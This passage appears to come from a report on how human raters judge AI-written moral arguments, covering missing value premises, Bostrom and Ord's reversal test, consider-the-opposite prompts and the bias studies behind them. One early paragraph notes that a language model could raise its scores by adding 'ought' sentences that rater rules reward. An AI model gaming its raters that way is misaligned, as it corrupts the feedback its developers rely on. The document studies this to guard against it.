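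A generous rater can hide the leap by adding a fact that the argument never stated. For example, they could complete A with "hospitals ought to use whichever policy saves the most lives, and they have found that opt-in does." That is a respectable argument, but A never said that hospitals had found this. Experts are tempted to do this too. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to score vague objections that pointed towards a better objection the rater already knew, and they warn that simple, obvious points are easy to read into a text. Reading B first could make the problem worse because the rater might carry B's premise over into A, though it might also help them notice that A lacks one. Raters should therefore add only the value premise and leave the stated facts as they are.

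**Rewarding arguments for stating their values.** The matched version of A states its premise, "Hospitals ought to do what most others do," but stating the premise doesn't make it any better. If raters treat a stated value premise as a merit in itself, the language model can earn higher scores by adding a sentence with "ought" in it. A developer can test for this by including the matched version in both the remedy group and the ordinary group. If it gets more votes against B in the remedy group than in the ordinary group, raters are probably rewarding it just for stating a premise.

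**Rejecting everything.** In one of Giovannelli and Kent's debates about free will, an AI debater argued that the experience of free will justifies holding people responsible for what they do. An opponent accused it of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The debater replied that it had stated the normative premise that practices are justified if they align with an essential structure of lived experience. The AI judge still sided with the opponent, 0.70 to 0.30, because the debater hadn't justified that premise.

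The judge had a point about this premise, since jealousy may be just as basic to human experience, and that wouldn't justify every practice built on it. But opponents raised the same objection against the normative claims of all three debaters, and Giovannelli and Kent report that the judge upheld it in nearly every case. In three other debates, the judge upheld about 60% of objections of all kinds, though those debates had different settings and two had different topics.

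Giovannelli and Kent see the pattern as evidence that the is-ought gap is an impartial check on normative claims, but it could equally mean that the judge could not tell better premises from worse ones. The same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played all the debaters and the judge, so that model's tendencies could explain the result. The rules may also have contributed. In another exchange, a debater tried to supply a missing premise during its rebuttal, and the judge counted this as a concession.

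A rater with the judge's standard could reject any moral argument. Facts alone can't justify a value premise, so each justification would need another value premise, which would itself need justifying. If raters must choose between two answers, a rater who has dismissed both A and B for resting on unproven values will decide by something else, such as length or a liking for opt-in. The vote would then be no better than one cast without the procedure. The instructions should instead have raters judge which argument's value premise is more acceptable. The false-alarm controls would show whether raters were objecting to harmless omissions.

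### Extra work and raters' effort

The procedure adds several minutes of work to each comparison, and raters may look for ways to avoid it. The best evidence comes from the experiment in which Beck and colleagues had people check an AI system's figures for company emissions. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

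Having to enter the correct figure made participants mark fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

That tendency could defeat the premise-writing procedure if it is badly designed. If raters have to write a premise only when they think one is missing, the quickest response is to decide that nothing is missing. Argument A would then benefit from a rule meant to expose its missing premise. Requiring an entry for every argument would help, though copying B's premise would still take less effort than working out A's. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. For moral arguments, this is another reason to have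 a third party write the premises.

Participants also caught 82% of spelling mistakes and mistyped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A missing normative premise is more like the second type of error, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the task was difficult and people were already trying. Giving raters a premise to judge might therefore help them find missing premises more than paying them more would.

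Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than either the bonus or the added work. People who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also flagged more correct figures. Starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones had no clear effect on later answers, so a few bad examples at the start of a session may not be enough to make raters more careful. However, emissions figures have correct answers, and participants had no reason to care which answer was right, whereas raters who already favour opt-in have a reason to accept A.

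## Reversal framing

Writing out the normative premise of Argument A exposes its weakness, but a rater who likes opt-in can find the premise absurd and still vote for A. Reversal framing addresses that preference by asking the rater to judge the opposite change, or the same change from the opposite starting point. Its inventors used it in a bioethics dispute to argue that opponents of a new technology were biased. Using it to make a rater reconsider requires weaker assumptions than using it to show bias.

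### The reversal test step by step

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord asked whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by some safe and affordable means, such as genetic engineering. Many people expect bad consequences, for example that cleverer people would invent worse weapons or get bored more easily. Bostrom and Ord suspected that status quo bias explained much of this opposition. Their test runs as follows:

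1. A critic believes that raising intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. The critic believes that lowering it would also make things worse.
3. So the critic must think that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction does harm.
4. A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.
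5. The critic therefore owes a reason why changing the present value could not improve matters.
6. If the critic has no such reason, there are grounds to suspect status quo bias.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is weaker for larger changes. Suppose a region lets people register as organ donors from the age of 16. Suppose also that the best age is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 22, and that results worsen at the same rate on either side of it. Raising and lowering the age by one year would both do harm only if the best age is within six months of 16, which has a 10% chance. For a five-year change, both would do harm if the best age is within two and a half years of 16, which has a 50% chance. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes.

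The calculation also treats 16 as if someone had chosen it at random. That is close to true for many biological traits. *Normal Human Variation* argues that evolution and social pressure set our natural capacities more or less blindly, so the resulting levels are unlikely to be the best ones by our own values. But a legislature that compared several ages before choosing 16 did not choose blindly, so it would be less of a coincidence if 16 turned out to be right.

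Some critics can easily answer the test. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children, seems to think that parents already have too much, so he doesn't have to defend the present level. The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a more awkward position. It doubted that much longer lives would be good, but it also said that it would not favour shorter ones and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should have given readers an argument.

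Nebel describes the reversal test as a fallible guide, since failing to produce an argument is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias. People with sound reasons are sometimes bad at putting them into words, and a biased person may have a respectable reason ready.

### Good reasons to keep what exists

One of the four replies Bostrom and Ord consider for meeting the burden appeals to adaptation. Evolution would have weeded out hearts that were much too large or small for the body, so the usual ratio is probably about right. They argue that this reply fails for intelligence, because modern life makes new demands, food is now plentiful enough to fuel larger brains, and evolution may never have produced some improvements. Evolution also selects for leaving descendants, which is different from living well. The nearest equivalent for a policy is repeated review, as when opt-in survives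 two inquiries that could have ended it.

Transition costs are another good reason to keep the status quo. The United States might be better off with metric units, but the disruption of switching might still outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord think transition costs are minor for intelligence enhancement, since society would bear them once and benefit permanently. They accept this objection to making everyone four inches taller, which would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.

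A defender of the status quo can also point to risk, if the possible losses from a change are larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that unforeseen results can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to acquire modern intelligence, unable to foresee literature or music. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, finds this example less convincing because the enhanced tribe would probably have lived longer, but there is no good reason to think it would have been happier.

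The fourth reply is that, on some ethical views, we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and have no general reason to create cleverer people in their place. Bostrom and Ord respond that existing people would be foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. Anyone who agrees should either accept that a small increase would be good for existing people or explain why their present level is ideal. The reply has a more practical form in organ donation. Some people never recorded an objection because silence legally meant no, and a region that switches to opt-out owes them at least a warning.

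Fairness may provide another reply. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in response to the test, argues that the well-off would get enhancements first, which would be seriously unjust to those who couldn't afford them. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether the world would improve if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. They admit that this doesn't work for someone of average welfare, because making that person either better or worse off creates inequality, so equality is at a local optimum there.

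Nebel raises a deeper challenge to the test. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. If Cohen is right, raising and lowering intelligence could both damage ways of life worth keeping. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because other reasons may outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) similarly conclude in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's view supports no sweeping objection to enhancement, though it may justify limits on how people pursue it.

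A region with opt-in might have a tradition of deliberate giving that opt-out would end. A rater who values that tradition has a reason to favour opt-in that depends on opt-in being the current system, and this is not bias. But the tradition is not part of Argument A, so valuing it gives the rater a reason to favour A's conclusion but no reason to think that A supports that conclusion well.

### The double reversal test

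Because people can overestimate transition costs and risks, Bostrom and Ord designed a second test meant to account for them. In their example, a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the harm, and using it seems clearly right. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Yet leaving the water clean has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancement is also strong in the ordinary world.

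The story separates two things called the status quo. One is the present level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which people preserve by leaving the water alone. Someone attached to the status quo can feel comfortable with both choices, but making both means accepting the enhancement they opposed.

The test doesn't always favour change. If average height were about to fall, society might have reason to give people growth hormone. It might also have reason to stop once the threat had passed, because extra height wouldn't bring enough benefit to justify rebuilding everything for taller people.

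The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which is often whether the benefits of a change justify the cost of making it. Suppose, for example, that opt-out organ donation is worth £6 million more to a region than opt-in, and that switching in either direction costs £10 million. Then an infection makes many organs unusable, and while it lasts the extra donors are worth £20 million. The region sensibly switches to opt-out. When the infection dies out, switching back would cost £10 million and lose the £6 million advantage, so the region sensibly stays. These are the two answers that Bostrom and Ord's test requires. But without the infection, switching to opt-out would have cost £10 million for a benefit of £6 million.

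(All these figures are invented.) The calculation is a weaker objection to Bostrom and Ord's own example. They stipulate that the therapy is affordable, and the cost of adapting schools and laws to more intelligent people arises only after the poison fades, so people have not yet paid it when they decide whether to let intelligence rise. With a donation policy, most of the cost comes at the first switch, so the region has already paid for the new register and the public campaign by the time anyone considers switching back.

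### Proof of bias or prompt for thought

Clarke discusses the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Nordmann thinks those who want society to act on a danger such as global warming have to show that the danger is real, but Bostrom and Ord expect people to justify their reluctance to embrace a technology that doesn't exist yet. He compares this to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution beyond all doubt. Clarke finds the comparison unfair because creationists ask for equal treatment and don't try to place a burden on the other side, and because opponents of enhancement have nothing like the evidence that biologists have for evolution.

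Nordmann also objects to a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. Someone might instead reject the idea that a human being is a set of quantities that engineers can adjust one at a time. That objection seems fair for intelligence, and it also applies to some policies, since the right registration age may depend on what schools teach about donation and whether parents can object.

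These objections count against using the test as proof. They count much less against using it as a prompt, because a rater answering a question on a labelling page doesn't have to prove anything. The same is true of the good reasons to keep what exists. If the question brings one of them to mind, the rater has learned something and may reasonably leave the vote unchanged. The instructions should still respect the objections by not telling raters that failing to think of a reason means they are biased, or that an unbiased person would change their vote.

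Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord need to state more clearly what the burden of proof involves, that they overlook one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise. The first two criticisms matter mainly when the test is used as proof. The third also limits its use as a prompt, because a question that doesn't fit the case will confuse raters or lead them to invent a bias. Weidemann's objection also applies to both uses. A rater who follows the infection story could conclude that transition costs don't matter, so developers should leave the double reversal test out of the labelling task.

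### Turning the test into rating questions

The original reversal test is about continuous quantities. Opt-in and opt-out are two separate options, and if nothing else is known, the current one has an even chance of being better. It would not be a surprising coincidence if the current option were best, so the fourth step of the argument fails here. A reversal question about a two-way choice has to rest on a different principle, that calling an option "current" doesn't by itself strengthen an argument for it.

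The wording also has to depend on what the argument appeals to:

| What the rater is judging | Example | Reversal question |
|---|---|---|
| An argument about a quantity | "People here can register at 16, and 15 would be too young." | Would 17 be too old? If so, what makes 16 right? |
| An argument for one of two options that doesn't rely on the local rule | "Most hospitals abroad use opt-in. So hospitals here ought to use opt-in." | Would this convince you as much if opt-out were already in force here? |
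| An argument that relies on what is common or current here | "Nearly every hospital here uses opt-in, so opt-in is right." | If nearly every hospital here used opt-out, would "so opt-out is right" convince you? |

The question about registration ages may have a good answer. If people can also consent to their own medical treatment at 16, a rater can explain why both 15 and 17 seem wrong. The argument in the table doesn't include that reason, but the rater now knows what is missing.

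The second question targets status quo bias, and the third targets the is-ought leap. Argument A would lose its factual premise if opt-out became the local rule, so the rater has to judge a mirror image of the argument. Someone who accepts A but rejects the mirror image learns that they were not persuaded by how common opt-in is, and may just like opt-in.

A rater might accept both versions, either from existence bias or for good reason. "Nearly everyone here drives on the left, so you should too" is a good argument, and so is the reverse where nearly everyone drives on the right, because both rely on the unstated premise that drivers ought to avoid collisions. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, changing the signs and everyone's memories overnight. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left, because their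 reasons for keeping it were coordination and the difficulty of changing. Hospitals, however, can have different donation policies without creating a similar danger. A rater who accepts both versions of A should therefore say why common practice matters in this case.

Some arguments have nothing to reverse. Suppose a nurse read a patient's diary, and an AI system argues, "The diary was lying open on the bed, so reading it was fine." This is an is-ought leap, but it concerns a single past act, with no quantity to adjust and no rule whose opposite might have been in force. To see the problem, raters would have to write out the missing normative premise, perhaps "people may read anything that is left open".

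Quantities at the end of their range cause a similar problem. If hospitals never take organs from people who have refused, a proposal to do so in 1% of cases has no opposite, because the rate can't fall below zero. If a moral rule forbids any higher rate, that rule explains why zero is best, and no further explanation is needed.

Raters should answer the reversal question for both arguments in a pair. If the question appeared beside only one argument, they could reasonably take it as a hint that this was the bad one. They should also hold the burdens of switching fixed, or an answer of "no" might only mean that they dislike those burdens.

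### Experiments that reversed the starting point

Many of the relevant experiments concern Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested the original story, 84% of participants (66 of 79) preferred to live in reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education gave the results for three versions of De Brigard's reversed story, in which students were already in the machine:

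| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The 13% result is the most striking but the least informative, since someone who values reality highly might still refuse to live in prison. The artist version is better evidence, because half the students stayed in the machine even though a luxurious real life was waiting for them. According to *Experience machine experiments*, each version had only 24 students, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Weijers adds that De Brigard never gave the original story to the same group of students, so some of the contrast with the 84% may reflect differences between the samples.

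Weijers changed Nozick's original story in steps until it became the one about a stranger who had already lived in the machine. Support for the machine rose by 40 points. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 of these, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and neutralising the status quo for the remaining 12, less than a third of the total. In an earlier version of the experiment, neutralising the status quo raised support from 48% to just over 60%, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

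Even those 12 points may not be pure bias, because people who leave or enter a machine could lose their friends. *Experience machine experiments* reports a later experiment in which 42% of 140 participants thought that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. In a separate group of 101, who read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. This group could no longer keep those relationships by staying in reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) names risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible influence on choices about the machine.

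Reversed starting points also occur outside thought experiments. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their existing combination and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper one. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred their existing combination and 5.8% preferred the other group's. These customers knew their starting point from experience, so the result is more realistic than one based on a story about a machine. But nobody assigned the service at random, and households may have arranged their lives around what they had.

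The machine and electricity results suggest that the starting point can greatly change people's choices, and that some of this effect isn't due to bias. But none of the participants judged an argument. A rater could prefer to stay in the machine, or to keep opt-in, and still recognise a bad argument for doing so.

### Whether the question changes the rater's judgement

In Weijers's main experiment, each participant responded to only one story. The results show that groups with different starting points answer differently, but not whether considering both starting points makes a person less biased. A developer needs to know that before adding a reversal question to a labelling page.

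Bostrom and Ord reason that because the reversal test is meant to remove status quo bias, if someone's considered judgement changes after taking it, the earlier judgement was biased. But people might change their answer to look consistent, or because the question made them suspicious of anything familiar. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* also presents the test as a debiasing tool, based on Bostrom and Ord's proposal. Their argument makes it plausible that the question would help, but doesn't show how much.

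The most likely failure is that raters answer the question sincerely but wrongly. In the earlier invented example, 64 of 100 raters choose A when opt-in is current, and about 58 would choose it without the status quo effect. If all 64 say that A would convince them just as much under opt-out, about six of them are mistaken, and neither they nor the developer can tell which six. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students doubted that they personally had shown the bias. A hypothetical question gives raters little to correct that impression, because reading a sentence about the other rule doesn't let them experience living under it.

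Asking the question before the vote should help, because raters who have already chosen A may want to defend their choice. A developer could compare the status quo term with and without the question. The question has worked if the term falls from 0.248 to near zero.

That comparison would still not show that raters had become better at noticing is-ought leaps. A question that only weakened their attachment to opt-in would, like a historical note, take about as many votes from a careful defence of opt-in as from Argument A. If the mirror-image question makes raters see that Argument A relies entirely on common practice, A should lose votes while the careful defence keeps nearly all of its own.

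## Asking raters to consider the opposite

A consider-the-opposite prompt is an instruction to ask how one would judge the material if it pointed the other way, or why one's first judgement may be wrong. Such prompts have reduced several biases, though usually not to zero. A version that researchers tried on moral dilemmas made no detectable difference to the biases it was meant to reduce. An argument like "The diary was lying open on the bed, so reading it was fine" gives a rater nothing to reverse, but the rater could still ask whether the open diary would seem like a good reason to someone who disapproved of reading it.

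### The same study with the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) traces several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. It credits Francis Bacon with noticing this failure first. If this explanation is right, making people think of those possibilities should reduce the bias.

Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 people in total. In one, people with views on capital punishment evaluated research on whether it deters murder. People tend to rate a study as better conducted when they like its result. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have given the same study the same rating if it had found the opposite.

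In the other experiment, participants had to test an impression of someone's personality. People often do this one-sidedly, for instance by asking a supposedly outgoing person about parties but never about evenings alone. Lord and colleagues prompted participants to consider the opposite, using both explicit instructions and materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

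Asking raters to consider the opposite gives them something specific to imagine. An instruction to be fair gives them a goal without a way to reach it, and most people who prefer Argument A presumably think they are already being fair.

The capital punishment experiment resembles the rating task in one important way, because participants had to judge how well a piece of evidence was put together, whatever they thought of its conclusion. But they were looking for faults in research methods and didn't have to notice a missing value premise.

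### Arguing against a suggested price

The best-documented evidence about how the method works comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains anchoring much as Lord and colleagues explain the biases they studied. Someone who considers whether a car is worth a high price, such as 5,000 marks, first tests the possibility that it is, and so recalls facts that fit a high price. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. In earlier studies, neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings about the bias reduced it.

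In the first experiment, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 experienced car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. Before asking half of them for an estimate, he said a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high) and asked for arguments against the figure.

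| Average estimate (marks) | He suggested 2,800 | He suggested 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counter-arguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Giving counter-arguments cut the gap by two thirds. Each average comes from only 15 people, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

The friend's doubts might have worked only by making it less awkward for the mechanics to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that politeness wouldn't explain why the method also worked on the low price, since nobody is offended to hear that their car is worth more. Experts who gave more arguments against the high price also tended to make lower estimates, but this correlation was weak (−.39) and not statistically significant at the usual level.

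In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two events in German politics, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next election. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%. The researchers presented these numbers as random, so students had no reason to stay close to them out of politeness. Some students then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and others listed none.

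Reasons against the event lowered estimates whether students had seen the 80% or the 20% anchor. After the 80% anchor, average estimates fell from 0.37 standard deviations above the mean to 0.26 below it. After the 20% anchor, average estimates were already too low, and they fell further, from 0.39 below the mean to 0.67 below. The gap between the two groups' average estimates didn't shrink by a statistically significant amount.

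This suggests that listing reasons moves people in the direction of the reasons, which corrects a bias only when the bias runs the other way. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has to know the direction of the bias, although Mussweiler and colleagues count it as an advantage that the people using the method don't need to know its direction or size. In the car experiment, the researchers knew the direction because they had created the bias themselves. A developer doesn't know which raters favour Argument A for bad reasons, and asking everyone for objections to A would also move those who had judged it correctly. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the method can distort an accurate judgement.

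Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call the method widely successful but describe three competing explanations of how it works. People may split the difference between two possibilities, become less certain and so move toward the middle, or judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it.

If either of the first two explanations is right, the prompt could change raters' votes without helping them understand A any better. They would vote more evenly, even on pairs where one argument is plainly better. The easy comparisons that reveal random voting would also reveal this.

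Axt and To also describe an experiment in which people saw information showing no link between personality traits such as riskiness and success as a firefighter, then estimated how well those traits predict success. People who explained two possible relationships made more accurate estimates than people who explained one, but a follow-up suggested that considering an alternative helped only when people found it believable. A prompt to imagine why opt-out might be right may therefore do little for a rater who thinks it absurd that silence could count as consent.

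### Trials with judges, buyers and retracted claims

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tried a related method on Swedish judges, who weigh arguments for a living. The judges read a short case in which a witness to an assault had served two years in prison for weapons offences, then said how much this counted against his credibility. Before answering, some wrote reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it wouldn't.

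Among 239 professional judges, 79% of those who wrote reasons said the conviction was irrelevant, compared with 76% of the others. None of those who wrote reasons thought it was clearly or strongly damaging, compared with seven of the 143 who didn't. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reasons had lowered the weight these judges gave to the conviction. For 372 lay judges the probability was 38%, so if anything, writing reasons slightly raised the weight they gave it.

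Most judges gave the conviction little or no weight, which left little bias to remove. The two groups of judges may also have differed, because 143 judges returned the ordinary questionnaire and only 96 returned the longer one with reasons. The researchers had no independent standard for the right answer. They counted a lower weight as less bias, although a prior conviction might be a fair reason to doubt some witnesses. A status quo swap avoids this problem because it varies something that should make no difference.

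Asking people to consider the opposite has had similarly modest effects on business decisions. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a 2024 experiment in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their ratings of its costs (d = 0.33) and their stated likelihood of using it again, from 73.5% to 68.2% (d = 0.31). It had no detectable effect on their ratings of service. Both reductions were significant on a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test.

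People may not need to think of the contrary reasons themselves. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, studied people who keep believing a claim after learning that it was made up. They asked one group to write at least three arguments for the opposite claim, and gave another group three such arguments to think about. They also tested awareness training, which teaches people about the bias. According to *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), awareness training and supplying arguments both outperformed an older technique in which people explain each possible hypothesis before reading the claim.

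Awareness training worked but warnings against anchoring did not, so a remedy that works on one bias may fail on another. If the developer supplies the arguments and gives every rater the same objection to A, the labels will partly reflect the developer's opinion of A.

### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Asking for more reasons can make the bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them who won, but varied the winner. Some then listed either two or ten ways the other side might have won.

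In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed if nobody had told them the result:

| What students did | Estimated chance of the actual winner |
|---|---|
| Didn't learn the result | 48.3% |
| Learned the result, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Learned the result, were asked for two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Learned the result, were asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% |

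Knowing the result raised students' estimates by about 10 points. Asking them to list ten alternatives roughly doubled this bias, to about 20 points, even though they listed nearly nine on average. Sanna and colleagues explain this by how hard the task felt. Students rated its difficulty 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two alternatives, and may have inferred from this that the other side had few ways to win.

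In the table, asking for two alternatives reduced the bias to 6 points, but this wasn't significantly different from the bias in the group that listed nothing. Sanna and colleagues therefore provide good evidence against asking for ten reasons, but only weak evidence for asking for two.

Later experiments support the explanation. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes, as people do when concentrating hard, showed more hindsight bias. In the experiments in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, but the trend reversed when people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. A developer could tell raters that objections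 may be hard to find because the topic is unfamiliar, but this might make them too ready to believe that hidden objections exist.

The right number of reasons to ask for therefore depends on how many come to mind easily. The car experts found an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one, which they thought was about right. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an earlier anchoring study, on the chance of a Republican winning the presidency, in which asking for just one reason against the anchor eliminated the effect.

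Asking raters for three objections to each argument could favour argument A, even though it would look even-handed. A has one serious fault, its missing premise. Raters might find that fault, struggle to find two more and conclude that A is fairly sound. B gives raters more to object to because it states its premise and makes a prediction about lives saved.

A developer can run a pilot to decide how many objections to ask for. Suppose that in a hypothetical pilot, 50 raters spend a minute listing objections to A, and 47 think of at least one but only 21 think of at least two. More than half would find it hard to think of two, so the developer should ask for one. The labelling page should also accept "I can't think of one", since forcing raters to search would recreate the feeling of difficulty that caused the backfire.

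### Philosophers who reflected for longer

The closest test on moral judgement is a follow-up to the 2012 study of order effects. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They randomly assigned half to a reflection group.

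Before the first case and after each one, the researchers told this group to consider arguments for and against the view that initially attracted them. They also told participants to consider how they might respond to different versions of the case or "different ways of describing the case". Each question appeared after a 15-second delay. This group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 in the control group.

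Every participant judged Switch, from the earlier study, and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the runaway boxcar's path. Switch's average rating on a seven-point scale of moral badness was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). The share who rated Push and Switch as equally bad rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the share rose from 46% to 70%.

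Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One option would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

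None of these effects was detectably smaller in the reflection group. Nor did philosophers who reported being familiar with framing effects, or having expertise in them, show a smaller framing effect than their colleagues. (The researchers did not, however, reproduce their 2012 finding that the order of the dilemmas changes which principles philosophers endorse.)

Reflection made people more likely to distinguish between their two boxcar cases. In the reflection group, 39% rated the two as equally bad, compared with 54% of the control group. But the order of the cases still influenced the reflection group's ratings.

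The experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in the order effect. Its power analysis gives a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. Because the statistical model codes each condition as +1 or −1, that corresponds to a difference between the two groups' order effects of

4 × ln(1.23) = 0.83 in log-odds

The average order effect on equivalence ratings was 2 × ln(1/0.63) = 0.92. If the effects with and without reflection differed by 0.83 around that average, they would be about 0.51 and 1.34, a reduction of roughly 60%. The framing effect was larger, about 1.99, so the same difference would be a reduction of only about a third. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reflection didn't remove most of either bias, but weaker evidence that it didn't reduce the order effect at all.

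Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that philosophers were responding sensibly to the wording by taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it looks. One reason is that the same wording had less effect in the second scenario than in the first.

The failure is strongest as evidence against brief, general instructions. The reflection group had several things to consider but didn't have to write anything down, so some may have spent the extra time rehearsing their first answer. They also weren't asked to restate the lives saved as deaths, which would have been like imagining the opposite result in the capital punishment experiment. The order effect may also have a different cause. Someone who condemns Switch after condemning Push may be trying to be consistent, and thinking of another possibility wouldn't necessarily change that.

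But we shouldn't blame every failure on a prompt that wasn't specific enough. Many of these philosophers knew about framing effects, and the researchers had explicitly invited them to redescribe the cases. If the hint doesn't help people with that training, ordinary raters probably need a question that spells out the alternative description. We don't know whether even that would be enough.

### A general prompt and a specific one

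For the donation example, a developer could choose between two prompts:

- **General:** Before you vote, think of one reason why your first impression of these arguments might be wrong.
- **Specific:** For each argument, look at the fact it starts from. Would this fact support the conclusion if you disliked the practice?

Most raters who like opt-in would probably answer the general prompt by thinking about the policy itself, for instance that opt-out might save more lives. That could weaken their support for opt-in without helping them notice what is wrong with A.

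The specific prompt is about the step from the fact to the conclusion. Unlike a reversal question, it leaves the policy in force unchanged and asks the rater to imagine having a different attitude to it. It should give different answers for arguments that look alike on the surface:

| Argument | Would the fact support the conclusion if you disliked the practice? |
|---|---|
| "Nearly every hospital here uses opt-in, so opt-in is right." | Hardly. The practice could be common and still be wrong. |
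| "Opt-out would save forty lives a year here at no cost to anyone, so we should adopt it." | Yes. Even someone who disliked opt-out would have to count the lives. |
| "Opt-in has survived two public inquiries that could have ended it, so it is probably worth keeping." | To some extent. The inquiries might have found faults and didn't. |

Raters who find it hard to imagine disliking opt-in could apply the same reasoning to a practice they do dislike. "Nearly every hospital here charges for parking, so charging for parking is right" has the same form as A, and few people who resent the charges would accept it.

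If biases arise because people don't think of contrary possibilities, the specific prompt should work better because it supplies one. With the general prompt, raters have to think of one themselves, as the philosophers did. The specific prompt also requires only one short answer per argument, so it is less likely to create the feeling of difficulty that made the students in Sanna and colleagues' study more biased.

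This is only a prediction. Lord and colleagues compared considering the opposite with an instruction to be fair, which doesn't show that a specific prompt beats a general one. Nobody appears to have compared the two on moral arguments. The change is also harder to imagine here than a study with the opposite result. Someone who has always approved of opt-in may not be able to imagine disliking it, and may report that A would still seem convincing.

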